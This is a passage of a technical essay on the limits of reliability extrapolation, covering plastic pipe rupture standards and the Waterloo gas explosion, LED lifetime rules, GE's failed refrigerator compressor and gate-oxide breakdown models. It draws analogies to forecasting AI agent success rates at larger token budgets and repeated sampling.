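| 20°C | 26,664 hours (3 years) | 11.9 MPa |
| 40°C | 2,515 hours (15 weeks) | 10.2 MPa |
| 60°C | 315 hours (13 days) | 8.7 MPa |

All 31 samples at 20°C were held at more than 11.9 MPa, and the last ruptured after 5,137 hours, so they contain no information about cracking. A single straight line fitted to them passes the standard's test of fit, with a probability of 0.12 against a threshold of 0.05.

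Extending the ductile line to 100,000 hours at 20°C gives a strength of 11.4 MPa. The cracking line, which the analysts fitted mostly to the hotter samples, gives 8.7 MPa. The straight line thus overstates strength by about 30% at 11 years, and by about 80% at 50 years. Predictions of life go much further wrong. At a stress of 10 MPa, the ductile line implies a life of about 620 years and the cracking line about six. (The 620 years is a rough figure, because the ductile formula fits the three temperatures poorly when combined.)

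A knee can be hard to confirm even with data on both sides of it. At 40°C, 25 of the 38 samples were on the cracking side. The standard's method compares the scatter around one line with that around two lines that meet at a knee, trying 50 positions for the meeting point. The two lines fitted clearly better, but the result was only just significant (p = 0.044), so a few points beyond the knee would probably not have been enough to confirm it.

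### The pipes that cracked

On 17 October 1994, gas from a half-inch plastic pipe exploded in Waterloo, Iowa, killing six people and injuring seven. The pipe had cracked where it joined a steel main. Two more fatal explosions followed while the NTSB was examining the problem. In San Juan, Puerto Rico, 33 people died in 1996 after propane leaked from a pipe that DuPont had made in 1982. In Lake Dallas, Texas, an explosion involving a pipe that dated from 1970 killed one person in 1997. The investigators listed similar accidents going back to 1971.

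The Waterloo pipe came from a company called Century and was made from a Union Carbide resin, DHDA 2077 Tan. Union Carbide's test results supported the strength rating it gave the resin, but they also showed an early change from ductile failure to cracking. The rating procedure treated both kinds of rupture as points on one line.

Selective reporting was a further weakness. Manufacturers ran the tests themselves, and the Plastics Pipe Institute did not audit them. NTSB investigators found that Union Carbide had left some unfavourable results out of its application for a similar black resin, which it also used to support the tan one. The employee in charge believed he could discard results he judged unrepresentative of the material. The company argued that the missing data might have been invalid.

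Minnegasco, a gas company in Minneapolis, rejected the resin after a much shorter test in March 1972, six months after workers had laid the Waterloo pipe and 22 years before the explosion there. The company kept sample pipes under pressure at 100°F (38°C) for 1,000 hours, about six weeks, and none of those made from DHDA 2077 Tan could pass consistently. Its engineers also continued tests past the required 1,000 hours until the samples broke.

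The NTSB concluded that the rating procedure "may have overrated" the strength and crack resistance of much gas pipe from the 1960s to the early 1980s. It had no national count of failures from cracking, but three of the four large operators with useful records ranked cracking second among causes of failure in their plastic pipe. Experts and published work suggested that cracking also ranked second for older pipe nationally, behind damage from digging.

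The wrong strength number does not explain the accidents by itself. Gas pressure at Waterloo was at most 25 psi. In a pipe whose wall is a tenth of its diameter, that causes a hoop stress of about 110 psi, far below the permitted 400. Almost all the cracked pipes in the NTSB's accidents had also been under an outside load, such as settling soil, a sharp bend or a rock. Engineers had largely left such loads out of their designs because they expected polyethylene to stretch and spread the stress, as it did in short tests, but this was no longer true once slow cracking took over. The projection had assumed that pipes would keep failing the way they did in short tests, and that mistake probably did more harm than the wrong strength number.

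The local gas company might have noticed the problem from its own leaks, but its leak database did not record each pipe's manufacturer, so the good average for plastic pipe as a whole hid the high failure rate of Century pipe. After the accident, staff spent several months matching leaks to manufacturers and found that Century pipe failed significantly more often. In 1999 the federal pipeline regulator, RSPA, advised operators to check Century pipe for leaks more often.

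### Bringing the bend forward with heat

A few engineers questioned the straight line in the 1960s and early 1970s. By the early 1980s, the industry accepted that heat could reveal within months a change that would take years at room temperature. In the ISO example, heating the pipe from 20°C to 60°C makes the knee appear 85 times sooner, after 13 days instead of three years.

In January 1986, the Plastics Pipe Institute stopped listing polyethylene materials whose trend line bent before 100,000 hours at 73°F, and D2837 gained the same requirement in 1988. Manufacturers still fit a line to 10,000 hours of data, but for polyethylene they must also use hot tests to support extending it.

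Slides from Walsh Consulting Services show how such a check works. It uses the equation

log t = A + B/T + C(log S)/T,

where t is time to failure in hours, T is temperature in kelvin and S is hoop stress. This is the Arrhenius relationship with an extra term that lets the effect of temperature vary with stress. Engineers take 12 results from two hot-test conditions, along with the strength that the straight line predicts at 50 years. Including this last point amounts to assuming that cracking sets in exactly then. They solve for A, B and C, and the equation gives a failure time for samples under a third condition. If the samples last longer than that on average, the bend should come later than 50 years, and the straight line stands up to that point.

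Some evidence suggests that these checks identify good pipe. A 1985 paper by S. A. Mruk, which the NTSB summarised, used hot tests to examine six polyethylene materials. The materials whose trends stayed straight through 100,000 hours had good records over as much as 20 years in the ground, and the others had poor or questionable ones. The sample is small, and Mruk classified the field records himself. ASTM International's *Standard Test Method for Obtaining Hydrostatic Design Basis for Thermoplastic Pipe Materials* (2025), the current D2837, also reports that room-temperature data for a number of approved materials extend beyond 120,000 hours without a knee. For those materials, engineers have directly observed the whole period covered by the tenfold extrapolation.

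The hot-test requirement applies only to polyethylene. For other plastics, users of D2837 must decide from outside evidence whether the straight line will continue after the test ends. ASTM International cites extensive long-term data on three of these plastics, including PVC, and warns that users who ignore a possible later downturn may overestimate strength.

### When ISO 9080 allows a factor of 100

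ISO 9080 goes further by tying the permitted extrapolation to the test temperature. Engineers take the geometric mean of the five longest times at one test temperature and multiply it by a factor that depends on how much hotter the test was than normal use. Samples that have not failed may count among the five. The table gives the factors for polyethylene and related plastics, next to the Arrhenius acceleration for a test at 110°C, calculated at the lower end of each range.

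| Test hotter than use by | Permitted factor | Arrhenius acceleration from 110°C |
|---|---|---|
| 10–15°C | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 15–20°C | 4 | 4.1 |
| 20–25°C | 6 | 6.7 |
| 25–30°C | 12 | 11 |
| 30–35°C | 18 | 19 |
| 35–40°C | 30 | 32 |
| 40–50°C | 50 | 56 |
| 50°C or more | 100 | 178 |

The factors reach 100 only when the temperature gap is at least 50°C. One year of results at 70°C can then support a forecast of 100 years at 20°C. The standard bases the factors on an activation energy of 110 kilojoules per mole (about 1.14 eV) for the cracking process, which it describes as conservative. A given temperature gap accelerates damage less when both temperatures are high, so basing the table on a 110°C test is cautious. Between 70°C and 20°C, the same formula gives an acceleration of about 720, seven times the permitted factor of 100.

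Engineers also need at least 30 results at each temperature, spread over five or more pressures, with at least four results above 7,000 hours and one above 9,000. The hottest test must be at least 15°C below the melting point. The factors do not apply to data from a single temperature, so engineers cannot use them to extrapolate from tests run only under ordinary conditions. For PVC, a gap of 30°C is enough for a factor of 100, because its assumed activation energy is higher. The permitted ratio therefore depends on knowledge of the material as well as on the length of the test.

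Engineers can extend the ductile line up to the time limit if the hot tests show no knee. If there is a knee, they fit the two kinds of failure separately and use the cracking line for times beyond it. In the standard's example, the longest times at 60°C average 9,698 hours. Because 60°C is 40 degrees above 20°C, the factor is 50, and the limit at 20°C is about 55 years. That is 94 times as long as the longest test at 20°C. The tests at 40°C alone would give a limit of only nine years, because the factor for a 20-degree gap is 6.

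A related standard, ISO 13761, applies the same reasoning to very long lifetimes. It normally uses a lifetime of 50 years, but allows longer ones at up to 20°C if tests at 80°C show no knee within half a year (ISO, 1996).

Modern pipe passes the tests for slow cracking by a large margin. In one test, technicians notch a sample and pull on it until it breaks. The Plastics Pipe Institute reports that, according to correlations from the early 2000s, lasting 500 hours in this test essentially ruled out slow cracking from internal pressure for 100 years. Two samples of the Waterloo pipe lasted 0.6 and 0.7 hours.

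### The sixfold limit for LED lamps

Makers of light-emitting diodes (LEDs) face a milder version of the problem. An LED usually dims gradually, and a common measure of its life is L70, the time until its light falls to 70% of the original level. Makers often have only 6,000 hours of data, about eight months, for a product they expect to last years.

Miller (2011), in *IES TM-21-11 Overview, History and Q&A Session*, explains the rule that the Illuminating Engineering Society adopted in its memorandum TM-21. Engineers average the light output of the samples, leave out the first 1,000 hours and fit the curve Φ(t) = Be^(−αt), where α is the rate of decay. The projected life is then

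L70 = ln(B/0.7)/α.

With at least 20 samples, a maker may report a life of up to six times the length of the test. With 10 to 19 samples the limit is 5.5 times, and with fewer than 10 the maker may not use the method. In Miller's example, a 6,000-hour test gives a calculated life of 36,392 hours, which the maker would have to report as more than 36,000 hours.

The committee that wrote the rule had good reason to distrust longer projections. In one set of data, results up to 6,000 hours implied a life of 60,000 hours, but results from 5,000 to 10,000 hours implied 30,000 hours. In another, the estimate rose from 30,000 hours to more than 60,000. Miller notes that 6,000 hours of data were not enough to choose between the candidate formulas, and that some formulas that fit the early results well did not match later ones.

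The number six, however, comes from a calculation of how far a projection could extend before measurement error made the fitted curve too uncertain. With 20 samples and a measurement uncertainty of 0.4%, typical of the laboratories the committee surveyed, the limit was about six times the test duration. With an uncertainty of 1%, it was 4.1 times. The calculation assumes that the exponential formula is correct, as the variance formula for a heat test assumes a straight line. The cap therefore limits the damage from a wrong formula only by keeping projections short. In the first example above, it would have reduced the claim from 60,000 hours to "more than 36,000", which is still higher than the later estimate.

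TM-21 also makes less use of high-temperature tests than ISO 9080 does. Engineers may use the Arrhenius formula to estimate the decay rate between two tested temperatures, but for a lamp that runs cooler than any tested sample, they have to use the results from the coolest test. Testing at a higher temperature does not let them project further in time.

### What would justify 100-fold for tokens

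Suppose an evaluator has tested an agent with up to 10 million tokens per task and found a straight inference-scaling curve. A sixfold limit like the one for LEDs would stop the projection at 60 million tokens, and D2837's tenfold extension would stop it at 100 million. Projecting to 1 billion would be a hundredfold extension, which ISO 9080 allows only with tests at higher temperatures and a well-studied failure process. These numbers come from plastics and lamps, so they are not safe limits for AI. But the pipe engineers needed outside evidence even to extend their line tenfold, and they had more reason to trust it than evaluators have to trust theirs today.

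The 20°C pipe samples are the closest match to the evaluator's data. They fitted a straight line acceptably because they all failed in the same way. An agent might similarly make steady progress for 10 million tokens and then start to lose track of its plan, or its notes might start to contradict one another. The curve would then bend towards a plateau, as some AI curves do. A late change could also help the agent, for example if it spent 50 million tokens building a tool that then solved many tasks with few tokens. More runs at 10 million tokens would not reveal either change.

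Evaluators can at least separate different kinds of failure, as ISO 9080 does. A run that reaches its cap while still making progress should count separately from one that has been repeating the same mistake for 2 million tokens. If the second kind becomes more common towards the end of the tested range, the projection needs a lower slope, even if the trend in overall success rate still looks straight. The Century pipe is also a reason to look at groups of tasks separately.

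An AI equivalent of the hot test would have to make problems that normally appear late in a run appear sooner. Evaluators could start agents with the cluttered notes and half-finished work that other agents left after long runs, then measure how many tasks they solve with the next million tokens. They would need to calibrate this method by comparing these agents with agents that had actually worked for 3 million or 10 million tokens, much as the pipe engineers needed results at more than one temperature. Even then, the test would cover only problems that can be passed on through those notes and files.

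## General Electric's refrigerator compressor: a passed test and a failed product

In the 1980s, General Electric (GE) tested a new refrigerator compressor under accelerated conditions for a year without a single failure. The company put more than a million of them into homes, where nearly all would have failed early if left in place. Without any test failures, GE's engineers had no trend to extrapolate, whereas the pipe makers had seen samples burst and could extend a trend, although its slope later changed.

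### From the test to the replacements

A compressor is the pump that circulates refrigerant through a refrigerator. GE was losing market share in the early 1980s, and between 1983 and 1986 it designed, tested and began producing a cheaper, more efficient rotary model. *Cold Competition*, a 1989 *Harvard Business Review* article by Magaziner and Patinkin, describes a design that cost less to make than a Japanese rival but needed more precise parts than any earlier mass-produced product. Priest and Sanchez, whose textbook draws on Thomas O'Boyle's *Wall Street Journal* report, write that it also needed powdered-metal parts of a kind GE had never made.

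Meeker (2021) reports in *Achieving Product Reliability* that GE stopped the accelerated test after one year with no failures, and that more than a million compressors were in service by 1987. The first failure came after a year and a half. GE replaced every compressor it could find, at a total cost of more than $450 million.

Owners still discuss the failures in a hobbyist forum thread called *Bad GE fridge compressor design from the 80s question*. One remembers a compressor that broke within a year in a house that was new in 1987. Another recalls receiving a letter from GE and a replacement of a different type. These decades-old memories are weak evidence and do not show which part failed.

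In March 1989 the *Harvard Business Review* still presented the project as proof that investment in technology and people could keep jobs in the United States. O'Boyle's report on the failures appeared in May 1990.

### How little zero failures proves

Suppose that each unit has the same probability p of failing during a test, independently of the others. The probability that none of n units fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

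p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −3.00. With no failures among 100 units, the true failure rate could be as high as 3%. With 1,000 units the limit is 0.3%, which would still allow 3,000 failures among a million refrigerators.

The same formula applies to an agent that fails a task in all 100 independent runs. An evaluator can be 95% confident only that the agent's success rate is below about 3%. If the rate were that high, 100 more attempts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. To be 95% confident that this chance is no more than 5%, the evaluator would need about 5,800 runs without a success.

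These limits apply only to the conditions and the period that the test reproduced. To extend them to a longer period, an engineer has to assume how the risk of failure changes with age. Chen (2023), in slides for a NASA electronics workshop, describes a common test of 231 parts for 1,000 hours. If none fails, engineers typically assume a constant failure rate, which gives an upper limit of about 13 failures per million hours of operation. Converting this limit to normal use also requires an activation energy, which engineers cannot estimate from a test without failures.

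A constant rate is a poor assumption for a part that wears out. Engineers often use the Weibull distribution instead, in which the share failing by time t is

F(t) = 1 − exp[−(t/η)^β].

Here η sets the time scale and β sets the shape. The failure rate is constant if β is 1 and rises with age if β is larger. If none of the n units has failed by the end of the test, (t/η)^β is at most about 3/n at that age. At r times that age, the limit is r^β times as large. The table shows the results for an illustrative sample of 100 units.

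| Age compared with the test period | Upper limit on share failed, β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 2 times | 6% | 11% | 38% |
| 5 times | 14% | 53% | nearly 100% |
| 10 times | 26% | 95% | nearly 100% |
| 100 times | 95% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

Almost every unit could therefore still fail a few years after a perfect test result. The last row matters most for token budgets. If an agent has no successes in 100 runs of 10 million tokens, its success rate at 1 billion tokens could still be 95%, even if its chance of success with each further token never rises.

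Observing a few failures may not be enough for a precise prediction. Meeker describes about 2,000 missile firings in which three rocket motors failed, all in older missiles. The fitted Weibull curve predicted that 46% of motors would fail by 20 years, with an interval from 2.3% to 99.99%. Its shape parameter, β, was 8.1, which was physically unreasonable, so the analysts used outside knowledge that β should be roughly between 1 and 5.

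A rough forecast can be enough for a decision. *Reliability Data Analysis Experiences* (Meeker, 2016) describes a set of 1,703 bearing cages, of which six had failed and the oldest had run for 2,220 hours. The design target was for no more than 10% to fail within 8,000 hours. The fitted curves reach 10% at about 6,500 hours if β is 1.5, 4,000 if it is 2 and 2,600 if it is 3. These forecasts differ by a factor of 2.5, but the design misses its target in all of them. GE's engineers had no failures to fit, so they could not have made even this comparison.

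### Why the test missed the fault

A small sample is unlikely to be the main explanation. If half of the compressors were going to fail within the period the test actually reproduced, a test of just ten units would have had a 99.9% chance of showing at least one failure. Either most failures came after that period, or the test did not speed up the process that broke compressors in kitchens. The known facts fit both explanations, and testing more units would have helped little in either case.

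In a home, a refrigerator's compressor starts and stops many times a day. Running it continuously in a test builds up hours quickly, but it is easy to overlook that this leaves out most of the starts and any damage that happens while the compressor is idle. In their 2013 article, Meeker and two co-authors called neglecting idle time a pitfall.

The most direct safeguard is to compare test failures with failures in the field. Escobar and Meeker's first guideline is that an accelerated test has to produce the same failure mode that occurs in use. Woo and O'Neal's *Reliability Design of The Newly Designed Reciprocating Compressor for a Refrigerator* describes a later case in which a laboratory test reproduced a thin valve's fracture that had occurred in customers' machines. GE had no field failures to compare with when it stopped its test. A smaller launch would have provided some before a million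 households had the new part.

Surviving units can also provide evidence if engineers measure gradual damage, as they did with the lithium-ion cells. Meeker describes how engineers estimated the lives of 40 backup batteries from a steady rise in resistance, without waiting for them to fail. The method works only if the quantity they measure is the one that eventually causes the failure.

Commercial pressure probably made the mistakes more likely and certainly made them more expensive, though it did not itself cause the compressors to fail. GE needed the new model quickly, and Priest and Sanchez use the case to show how hard it is to balance "getting it right and getting it fast". Meeker considers multiple mistakes the common element in reliability disasters, and this case fits. The harm would have been much smaller if GE had treated a year without failures as a reason for a limited launch.

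### Pitfalls that carry over to token budgets

Meeker and Escobar (1998) warned in *Pitfalls of accelerated testing* that the extrapolation in these tests raises serious concerns even when engineers use a physics-based model. The 2013 article added a longer list of pitfalls, including extreme extrapolation and too little information on times to failure. Several known pitfalls have counterparts in agent evaluation, but these are analogies, not evidence about how agents behave.

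#### Unrecognised failure modes

Meeker describes a six-month test of 66 washing-machine motors in which each month represented 3.5 years of use. Seven motors failed because of a plastic part that nobody had expected to break, and seven because of their bearings. The first failure came at 4.5 simulated years, in the sixth week. If the engineers had stopped after a month, they would have seen no failures and would not have known that the plastic part was a problem. Similarly, an agent might use a method, such as systematically searching a program's inputs, that succeeds only after 50 million tokens, so a test capped at 10 million would not reveal that it works.

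#### One failure mode that hides another

As with the parachute nylon, the damage that dominates in a hot test may be unimportant in normal use. Suppose a device can fail by corrosion or by cracking. At 80°C, corrosion takes 1,000 hours and cracking takes 5,000, so nearly every unit fails by corrosion. If corrosion has an activation energy of 1.0 eV and cracking 0.3 eV, then at 10°C corrosion takes about 380 years and cracking about six and a half, so in normal use the units would fail by cracking, which the test would rarely show.

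Agent runs that end at the first success leave a similar gap in the evidence, though this is again only an analogy. If the agent solves most tasks by recognising a familiar bug, the evaluator does not learn whether it could also have found a slower solution, the ability that would matter on unfamiliar tasks at a large budget.

#### Stress that slows failure

Escobar and Meeker use the term deceleration for an acceleration factor below 1, meaning that units last longer on test than in normal use. Some voids in integrated circuits, for example, form less readily under high stress. In *Wrong Method*, Porter describes valves that failed at one temperature but worked well at any higher or lower one, so a test at a few fixed temperatures could easily have missed the fault. When an AI agent's run is measured in tokens, the equivalent of deceleration is a hint that is meant to shorten the run but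 leads the agent away from a quicker solution it would have found alone.

#### Prototypes that differ from the product

Engineers often have to test early units, perhaps built by hand, before the factory is ready. These units may meet a very fine tolerance that a production line cannot hold across a million units. GE's compressor needed such precision that this was an obvious risk, whether or not it contributed to the failures. A similar mistake would be to test a model with simple software and a small budget, then assume the result holds for users who give it better tools and 100 times as many tokens.

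#### Extreme extrapolation

In 1972 the telephone company AT&T introduced a radically new lead-acid battery, with a predicted life of 70 years based on an accelerated test. It installed hundreds of thousands during the 1970s. Meeker reports that problems began in 1978 and that AT&T had to replace a large proportion of the batteries. Even if the test had lasted two years, the predicted life would have been 35 times as long as the test.

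A more flexible formula can make a long extrapolation worse. Escobar and Meeker describe an analysis of light-emitting diodes that let the effect of temperature depend on the electric current. The new formula fit the high-stress results better but predicted a shorter life in normal use than under the test conditions. Similarly, if an evaluator added a term to an inference-scaling curve to fit a slight upturn at 10 million tokens, that term could dominate the forecast for 1 billion.

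## Chip insulators: two formulas that fit the same test data

Even a simple formula with two adjustable constants can go badly wrong outside the tested range. Since the 1980s, chip engineers have argued over two such formulas for the life of the insulating layer in a transistor. Both have plausible physical explanations and fit ordinary test results well, but their predictions for normal use can differ by a factor of millions.

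### How the insulator fails

The voltage on an electrode called the gate switches a transistor's current on and off. A thin layer of silicon dioxide, the gate oxide, separates the gate from the silicon that carries the current. The strain on this layer depends on the electric field, which is the voltage divided by the layer's thickness. Five volts across 10 nanometres produces a field of 5 megavolts per centimetre (MV/cm).

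Under an electric field, defects slowly build up in the oxide until they form a conducting path and the layer short-circuits, usually without warning. Engineers call this time-dependent dielectric breakdown. To see breakdown within hours or days, they hold test devices at a high constant voltage and record when the current jumps. Most such tests use fields above 10 MV/cm, according to Suehle's *Metrology Development at NIST for Characterizing Wear-out and Reliability of Thin Gate Dielectrics*. Blish and Durrant's industry guide, *Semiconductor Device Reliability Failure Models* (2000), uses 4 MV/cm as its example for an office computer.

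### The E model and the 1/E model

The E model, whose best-known advocate was Joe McPherson of Texas Instruments, is

ln(life) = a − γE,

where E is the field and a and γ are constants at a given temperature. In McPherson's account, heat occasionally breaks weak chemical bonds in the oxide, and the field makes this easier by stretching them. Each extra MV/cm lowers the activation energy by the same amount, so by the Arrhenius model it divides the life by the same factor. Blish and Durrant put γ at 2.5 to 3.5 per MV/cm for thin oxides, which means that each extra MV/cm shortens life 12- to 33-fold.

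The 1/E model came from Chenming Hu's group at Berkeley:

ln(life) = b + G/E.

Here the damage comes from current, which flows when a strong field pulls electrons through the oxide by quantum tunnelling. Chen, Holland and Hu (1985), in *Electrical Breakdown in Thin Gate and Tunneling Oxides*, proposed that fast electrons knock others loose, leaving positive charges called holes. Holes trapped near the negative electrode strengthen the field there until the oxide breaks down. In a later version by Schuegraf and Hu (1994), *Hole injection SiO2 breakdown model for very low voltage lifetime extrapolation*, the holes enter the oxide from the positive electrode. The field appears in the denominator because both the tunnelling current and the supply of holes fall very steeply as the field weakens.

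### A factor of 1.4 in the test and 23 million in use

Blish and Durrant give G as about 350 MV/cm and e^b, the constant that sets the time scale, as about 10⁻¹¹ seconds. Suppose an engineer's results at 9 and 11 MV/cm agree exactly with the 1/E model. Fitting the E model to the same two results gives a γ of 3.54, about the top of the guide's range, so neither formula looks unreasonable.

| Field (MV/cm) | Life, E model | Life, 1/E model | Longer life divided by shorter |
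|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 11 minutes | 11 minutes | 1 |
| 10 | 6.3 hours | 4.4 hours | 1.4 |
| 9 | 9 days | 9 days | 1 |
| 8 | 10 months | 3.2 years | 3.8 |
| 7 | 29 years | 1,600 years | 57 |
| 6 | 990 years | 6.8 million years | 6,900 |
| 5 | 34,000 years | 800 billion years | 23 million |

The gap has a simple formula. If the two models agree at fields E₁ and E₂, the log life in the 1/E model exceeds the log life in the E model by

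G(E − E₁)(E − E₂)/(E × E₁ × E₂).

At 10 MV/cm this is −0.35, so the formulas disagree by a factor of 1.4. At 5 MV/cm it is 17, a factor of 23 million. Between the two test fields, both distances in the numerator are small. Below both test fields, the distances grow as the field decreases and the denominator shrinks, so the disagreement grows much faster than the distance from the data.

Testing a third group of devices at 10 MV/cm could in principle show which model is right, but the two predictions there differ by only a factor of 1.4. A 1% error in the field would change the predicted life by the same factor. In an oxide 10 nanometres thick, 1% is 0.1 nanometres, less than the length of a silicon-oxygen bond. If the oxide in this middle group were on average that much thinner than the engineers believed, lives that followed the E model would appear to follow the 1/E model.

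Both lifetimes predicted at 5 MV/cm are for a single transistor, so they don't show whether a whole chip will last. Suppose a chip has a million transistors and fails when the first one breaks down. If at most one chip in 10,000 may fail within ten years, then at most one transistor in 10 billion may fail in that time. If transistor lifetimes follow a Weibull distribution with β = 2 (an illustrative value), a transistor's typical life must be a million years, or 100,000 times the ten-year target. Under the E model, the highest field at which transistors would last that long is 4.0 MV/cm. Under the 1/E model, it is 6.2 MV/cm. For the same voltage, an engineer who trusts the E model therefore has to make the oxide about 1.5 times as thick as one who trusts the 1/E model.

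### Testing at lower fields

Data closer to normal use help in two ways. If the lowest test field is 7 MV/cm instead of 9, and the models agree at 7 and 11, they differ by a factor of 7.5 at 9 MV/cm, which a test can easily detect. The gap at 5 MV/cm also falls, from a factor of 23 million to about 55,000. But in the worked example, a test at 7 MV/cm would take 29 years or 1,600 years, depending on the model.

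Engineers shortened the tests by heating the devices. Raising the temperature from 25°C to 200°C would cut the 29 years to about five hours and the 1,600 years to 12 days, assuming an activation energy of 0.75 eV, near the middle of the range Blish and Durrant give. Suehle and co-workers at NIST, the US standards agency, tested oxides 22 nanometres thick at temperatures up to 400°C. Above 7 MV/cm, the two models fitted the data almost equally well. At lower fields, the measured lifetimes departed from the 1/E model, but the logarithm of lifetime still followed a straight line against the field, as the other model predicts.

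Heat also changes the effect of the field, so predicting from hot tests requires another assumption. In McPherson's theory, γ is inversely proportional to absolute temperature. With the constants in the industry guide, it falls from 2.8 per MV/cm at 25°C to 1.2 at 400°C, so an engineer who used the γ from the hottest test would predict far too short a life at room temperature. The NIST team therefore measured γ at several temperatures, on oxides from different manufacturers.

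Suehle concluded that the results provide a formula for extrapolation but do not prove the mechanism behind it. Blish and Durrant went further and took the good fit at low fields as strong evidence that the field itself drives the damage in normal use. McPherson contributed to their guide, so it isn't an independent assessment of his theory.

*Identification of the (root E+1/E)-dependence* describes much longer tests of a different insulator, the porous material between the wires of a chip. The low-field tests ran for more than a year. The researchers fitted several formulas and compared their predictions with the lifetimes observed at low field. A "lucky electron" model, fitted at high fields, gave the best predictions. In this model, damage comes from the few electrons that gain unusually high energy, and the formula combines a term in the square root of E with a term in 1/E. Fitting the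 formula to the lifetimes gave constants of 32 and 14.5, and separate measurements of the material's electrical conduction gave 31 and 14. This agreement supports the model better than a good fit alone would, because the second pair of constants did not come from the lifetimes.

In *Low field TDDB of BEOL interconnects using >40 months of data*, Croes, Roussel and colleagues (2013) at the Belgian research centre imec gathered more than 40 months of low-field results on similar insulators and compared how probable each formula made them. Croes and Tokei (2010) had already stated their finding in the title *E- and √E-model too conservative to describe low field time dependent dielectric breakdown*. Low-field tests had supported the E model for thick gate oxide, but they counted against it for these insulators. An engineer therefore can't assume, without new tests, that the formula that best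 fits one insulator will also best fit another.

### Evidence about the mechanism

The dispute also led researchers to test the physical explanations directly. In *Impact of the Trapping of Anode Hot Holes on Silicon Dioxide Breakdown*, Vogel, Heh and Bernstein compared oxides filled with trapped holes with oxides from which they had removed the holes. The trapped holes made no difference to breakdown. At higher temperatures, the oxide trapped fewer holes but broke down after less charge passed through it, the opposite of what would be expected if trapped holes were the limiting step. This is strong evidence against the 1985 explanation, though the three researchers accept that holes may still help create defects.

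Reversing the voltage across an oxide, which swaps the positive and negative electrodes, can change the oxide's life even at the same field strength. The physical theory behind the E model also cannot explain this, because it considers only the strength of the field, as Li, Shekhar and colleagues (2024) note in *A Review on Gate Oxide Failure Mechanisms of Silicon Carbide Semiconductor Devices*.

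Both processes may be at work. *Unifying the Thermal-Chemical (TC) and Anode-Hole-Injection (AH) Gate-Oxide Breakdown Models* (2001) combined them in one model, and Li and colleagues describe a simple version:

1/life = 1/life(E) + 1/life(1/E).

The rates of damage add up, so the faster process largely determines the insulator's life. Each side could then be right about part of the range, with damage from current dominating in a high-field test and bond-breaking dominating in normal use. One reaction replaced another in much the same way when the parachute nylon cooled.

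### A third formula for thinner layers

Manufacturers kept making oxides thinner, but Blish and Durrant recommend the two models only for layers thicker than about 4 nanometres. An electron can cross a thinner layer without losing energy on the way, so the energy it delivers depends on the voltage rather than the field. Researchers found that the life of these thinner layers is proportional to 1/Vⁿ, where V is the gate voltage. This is the same inverse power law that generator insulation follows. *Universality of power-law voltage dependence for TDDB lifetime in thin gate oxide PMOSFETs* (2005) reports values of n from 40 to 45 in most of the conditions tested. At those values, a 10% cut in voltage lengthens life by a factor of roughly 70 to 115.

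For a layer of fixed thickness, the power law also fits the two results in the worked example. With an exponent of about 35, it predicts a life of 24 million years at 5 MV/cm, far from both earlier answers.

*Is the power-law model applicable beyond the direct tunneling regime?* describes a test of the three formulas, written in terms of voltage, on an oxide 6.1 nanometres thick. The researchers fitted the formulas to breakdown times of up to 10,000 seconds (just under three hours), then ran longer tests at lower voltages. Only the power law matched these longer tests. But Wu and Suñé (2009) studied oxides over a wide range of thicknesses, voltages and temperatures and argued for a formula in 1/V instead, at least where electrons tunnel in the way the 1/E model assumes.

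The choice of formula had practical consequences. *Field Acceleration for Oxide Breakdown* (2000) notes that the 1/E model disagreed with recent low-voltage data, but that the E model gave very pessimistic forecasts for thinner oxides. Weir, Alam and Silverman later found in *Low Voltage Gate Dielectric Reliability* that one of the two main transistor types could safely run at higher voltages than engineers had thought, but they still had doubts about the other type.

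Device failure was also harder to detect with very thin oxides. Suehle found no detectable jump in current when a 3-nanometre layer broke down. Electrical noise was a better sign, rising more than 10,000-fold while the current rose only 10%. A test that counted only sudden jumps in current could miss the first breakdown and overstate the device's lifetime.

### When the evidence does not settle the choice

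Li and colleagues describe the choice between the E and 1/E models as still unresolved for silicon carbide devices, which are used in high-power electronics and also have a silicon dioxide layer. In three sets of tests they reviewed, γ was about 9 to 10 per MV/cm at the highest fields but about 4 to 5 at somewhat lower ones. In one set, it fell from 9.99 to 4.13. Extending that set's steeper line down by another 4 MV/cm, instead of the flatter one, would overstate life by a factor of about 15 billion.

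This result complicates the usual advice to report the more cautious formula. For silicon chips, the E model predicts the shortest life of the three formulas, so designing to it sacrifices some voltage or speed but is unlikely to cause early failures. In silicon carbide, an E model fitted only at the highest fields would dangerously overestimate life. Whether a formula is cautious therefore depends on which other formulas were tried and which data were used to fit it.

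The cautious choice of formula also depends on the decision. A chip maker should plan for the shorter life, whereas an evaluator concerned about an AI agent's dangerous abilities should plan for the higher success rate. If a straight line and a curve with a ceiling fit the results at the tested token budgets equally well, the evaluator should report the line's forecast as the cautious one and the curve's beside it, so readers can see how much the forecast depends on the choice of formula.

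## Ten thousand attempts per problem: predicting success from repeated sampling

Researchers who give a language model the same problem many times can check their forecasts much sooner than chip engineers, who could not wait decades to see which formula was right. Each short attempt takes little compute, so the researchers can make thousands, forecast from a few and compare the forecast with the rest. This is parallel scaling, so the results provide little evidence about single long runs, such as those of up to 100 million tokens in the UK cyber tests.

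### The original experiment

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Bradley Brown, Jordan Juravsky and colleagues gave models up to 10,000 independent attempts at each problem. The problems covered school-level mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH), formal proofs (MiniF2F-MATH), programming contests (CodeContests) and real software faults (SWE-bench Lite). On SWE-bench Lite, where each attempt is a whole agent run, they stopped at 250. A problem counted as solved if at least one attempt was correct.

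| Model and benchmark | Solved with one attempt | Solved with many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, CodeContests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) |
| Pythia-160M, MATH | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 attempts) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |

For some models, the share of solved problems rose in a nearly straight line on a logarithmic axis over several orders of magnitude. Most of the curves also fitted the formula

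share solved ≈ exp(−a × k^(−b)),

where k is the number of attempts and a and b are positive constants. The fit was poor for one model on the formal proofs. Brown and colleagues fitted the formula to whole curves, so the good matches describe the data but do not test a forecast.

Pythia models solved no CodeContests problems, even with 10,000 attempts per problem. By the 3/n rule for tests without failures, applied here to successes, the chance of solving any one of these problems is probably below 0.03% per attempt. We still can't predict from this what a million attempts would achieve.

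### Recognising a correct answer

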